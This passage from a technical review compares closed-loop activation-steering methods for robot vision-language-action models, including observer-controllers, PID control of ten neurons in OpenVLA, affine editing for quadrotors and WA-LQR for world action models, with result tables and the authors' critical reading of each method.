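When the estimate is too low, ξ_min replaces ξ_max. Suppose the observer estimates a lift of 0.25 m, the upper limit ξ_max is 0.10 m, and w has length 2. The push then has length 0.15/2 = 0.075 and points in the opposite direction to w.

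Across four models, the observers explained 81% to 100% of the variation in the arm's position. They were less accurate for the movement the model was about to make, especially on data from real robots. The position is easier to recover because most of these models receive it as an input.

### Limits on height, grasps and objects

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the controller on π0.5, first in LIBERO, a simulator of household tasks. The robot had to lift an object by at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying it. The controller met these limits far more often than the unsteered model, and the robot still completed most tasks. Fixed steering with Häon and colleagues' method met the 10 cm maximum in about 74% of runs and the 20 cm minimum in none.

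However, simply clipping the commanded movements also worked well, so there may be little reason to change the model's activations when a target is this easy to measure. Steering was more useful for preferences such as "hold the mug by its handle", which are hard to express through clipping. The table shows the percentage of times the robot made the preferred choice.

| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Prompt | Fixed steering | Observer and controller |
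|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base (simulated) | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by the handle (real arm) | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (real arm) | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real arm) | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

Each test on the real arm had 50 runs per method, so a method that scored 100% could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. For the blender and oven, the researchers counted a run as successful if the robot picked up the object it chose, whether or not it could have finished the task.

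The controller responds to the observer's estimate, not to a sensor on the arm. It guarantees that this estimate is within the limits right after the push. In the mug test, the estimate met the limits by construction, but the robot still gripped the mug by the rim and put a finger in the coffee in 26% of runs.

### A PID controller for ten neurons

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) use the physical measurement itself as feedback. Their system, CTRL-STEER, steers ten neurons in OpenVLA. To choose them, they found the 20 words that each neuron promotes most and averaged those words' embeddings, weighted by probability. For each of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", they found the five neurons whose averages were closest to that word's embedding. They then removed neurons with mixed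 meanings by hand and kept the best ten.

At each step, the error e(t) is the target minus the measured speed or height. The target speed is 30 cm/s, and the target height is twice the arm's initial height. A PID controller computes

signal(t) = 4·e(t) + 0.5·(sum of errors) + 1·(e(t) − e(t−1))

and applies the same signal to all ten neurons. The researchers limit it to between 0 and 20 because stronger pushes had harmed task performance.

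The table averages their results over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, with 20 runs per task. Fixed steering used strengths of 5, 10 and 20.

| Method | Speed (cm/s) | Success, steering speed (%) | Height (m) | Success, steering height (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 14.2 | 71.4 | 0.79 | 71.4 |
| Fixed, 5 | 14.4 | 71.6 | 0.79 | 70.8 |
| Fixed, 10 | 14.1 | 57.9 | 0.79 | 71.3 |
| Fixed, 20 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 27.4 |
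| PID | 14.3 | 72.5 | 0.79 | 71.0 |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1 | 0.79 | 73.9 |

PID control did far better than strong fixed steering on task success but had almost no effect on tracking. Average speed rose by about 0.02 cm/s, while reaching the target required an increase of nearly 16 cm/s. Babu and colleagues point out that averages are misleading because the arm has to slow down to grasp things, but their alternative measure, which counts only speed above 20 cm/s, was the same with and without PID control. Their similar measure for height rose by 1.5%. In these tests, the controller seems to have preserved task success mostly by barely changing the arm's behavior.

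One possible reason is the size of the signal. At 14 cm/s, the error is 16 cm/s. If the formula uses centimeters per second, the proportional term alone is 64, so the signal reaches its limit of 20, a strength at which nearly every task failed under fixed steering. If it uses meters per second, the error is 0.16, the proportional term is 0.64, and 20 steps of accumulated error add 1.6, for a total less than half the weakest fixed strength. The success rates fit meters per second better.

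The choice of neurons may also matter, because feedback can't correct an error if the signal doesn't reliably change the measured quantity. The six words form three pairs of opposites, and a signal that raises "up" and "down" neurons together has no obvious effect on height.

PID control did raise speed on a second set of simulated tasks, BridgeData V2, from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s, about 15% of the way to the target. Success rose from 40% to 45.8%. Fixed steering at 20 reached 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%.

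The learned controller did better still on these tasks, with a speed of 21.4 cm/s and 48.9% success. Babu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, separately for each task, with rewards for speed or height and for completing the task. While running, it receives the neurons' activations, its own last output and the elapsed time, but no feedback on speed or height.

### Controllers that follow a measured target

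Steering activations can track a physical target closely, at least in a small model. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) steers a navigation policy, not a VLA, for eight simulated quadrotors. Each quadrotor had to follow a changing target velocity on the way to its goal. The paper's method cut the average velocity error from 0.322 to 0.085 m/s, while the share of quadrotors that reached their goals safely stayed at about 89%. A fixed push to the activations reduced the error only to 0.305 m/s, and a correction based on a linear probe, adapted from Buurmeijer and colleagues, reduced it to 0.294 m/s.

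The controller edits sparse autoencoder features that correlate with velocity. At every step, a small network uses information about the velocity target to set how much to multiply each feature by and how much to add to it. Das and colleagues trained this network in the simulator, with a reward for tracking and a penalty for crashes. A version that could only add to the features still kept the error to 0.129 m/s, but 80.6% of its runs were collision-free, compared with 99.0% for the full version.

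Unlike the PID controller, this controller adjusts each feature separately and has learned from experience how its edits change the flight. Das and colleagues also tested a formation-keeping version on real quadrotors. But the layer they edited has only 30 dimensions, and they have not tried the method on a VLA.

For VLAs, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, measure what each push does before using it. They learn a set of steering directions without labels, then record the average movement m of the gripper's predicted endpoint when they add each direction at strength 1. Each time the policy plans a new chunk, the controller calculates the difference d between the target position and the endpoint the policy would otherwise reach. In the simpler of two versions, it picks the direction whose movement best matches d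 and sets

α = d·m / ‖m‖²

up to a maximum strength. If the gripper should end 6 cm further left and a direction moves it 4 cm left, the strength is 1.5. An error in this push can be corrected when the policy plans its next chunk from a new camera image.

On a set of difficult LIBERO tasks, this approach raised π0.5's success rate from 5.3% to 20.6%, using exact object positions from the simulator. On a real robot arm, the average score rose from 32% to 79%. Gökmen and colleagues argue that steering only makes existing motions more likely, because it can't make an action chunk possible if its probability was zero. This limit is weaker than it seems, because a smooth process that starts from Gaussian noise gives every chunk some probability, however small.

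### Optimal control of world action models

A world action model predicts future camera images as well as the robot's actions. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) presents WA-LQR, a controller that steers such models to cope with a moved camera, a different initial gripper position or noisy images. WA-LQR adapts the LQR approach of A-LQR.

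WA-LQR relies on a model of the dynamics of the network's layers, not of the arm. It compares activations from good and bad conditions, such as clean and noisy images, and keeps the 64 directions that capture most of the difference. Within this smaller space, a matrix approximates how each layer changes the activations. WA-LQR then computes its gains, setpoint and error much as A-LQR does, from activations alone, so the control loop uses no physical measurements.

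The table shows average task success, in percent, for three models.

| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed steering | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy images | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT, noisy images | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
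| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA, noisy images | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The standard errors are about 4 to 5 points, so many of the differences between fixed steering and WA-LQR could be due to chance. Fixed steering did better with noisy images on Cosmos-Policy, but only at the right strength. Its success rate fell from 67% at a strength of 0.1 to 33% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2.

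On LingBot-VA, WA-LQR made little difference, while fixed steering clearly did harm when the images were noisy. Hong and colleagues had expected weak results on this model because a linear boundary poorly separated its activations in good conditions from those in bad ones. They also found no direction that worked for every task, so on Cosmos-Policy they transferred directions only between tasks with similar activations.

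Other researchers build directions from successful and failed runs. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell the two apart and used the classifiers' weights as directions for fixed steering, which raised π0.5's success rate on 15 tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%. They had to test whether to push along or against each direction, because a direction that predicts failure doesn't necessarily cause it. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback by tracking how one internal feature rises and falls during a run. It steers only when this pattern looks more like that of failed runs than successful ones. With 24 recorded runs per task, success rose by about 10% relative to the unsteered models. The two methods were tested on different tasks, so these gains don't show whether feedback helped.

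### Measured and judged targets

LiSeCo's correction and A-LQR both came from work on language models and needed only moderate changes for robots. Their weaknesses carried over too, as the mug test showed. The robot results also suggest that tests of steering in language models should report how closely steering reaches its target separately from how well the model still does its task, because a controller that barely steers will score well on the second measure.

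The sensor doesn't carry over. A speedometer's reading comes from outside the model, so changing the activations can't change the reading without changing the speed. Researchers can also measure how far one unit of steering moves a gripper, and that distance is the true response to a push in Erramilli's formula for observer errors.

Measuring honesty or helpfulness requires a probe or a judge. A probe may read the same activations that the controller has just changed. A judge, usually another language model, can score a reply only after the steered model has written at least part of it. The judge's scores also have no physical unit, so an increase from 20 to 25 may not represent the same change in honesty as an increase from 70 to 75, and a controller gain that works at one end of the scale may be wrong at the other.

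Robots also have to estimate their own state, because sensors rarely capture all of it, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. Engineers can often check such an estimate later against a direct measurement, but there is no direct measurement of a model's honesty.

Whether a controller can use direct feedback depends more on the target than on the machine. Someone has to label whether a robot has chosen a safe object for a blender, but a program can count the words in a chatbot's reply or the number of times an agent calls a tool, so a controller could regulate either with direct feedback. Text is still harder to correct gradually than a robot arm's motion, because an arm usually moves only a short distance between measurements, while text changes in jumps.
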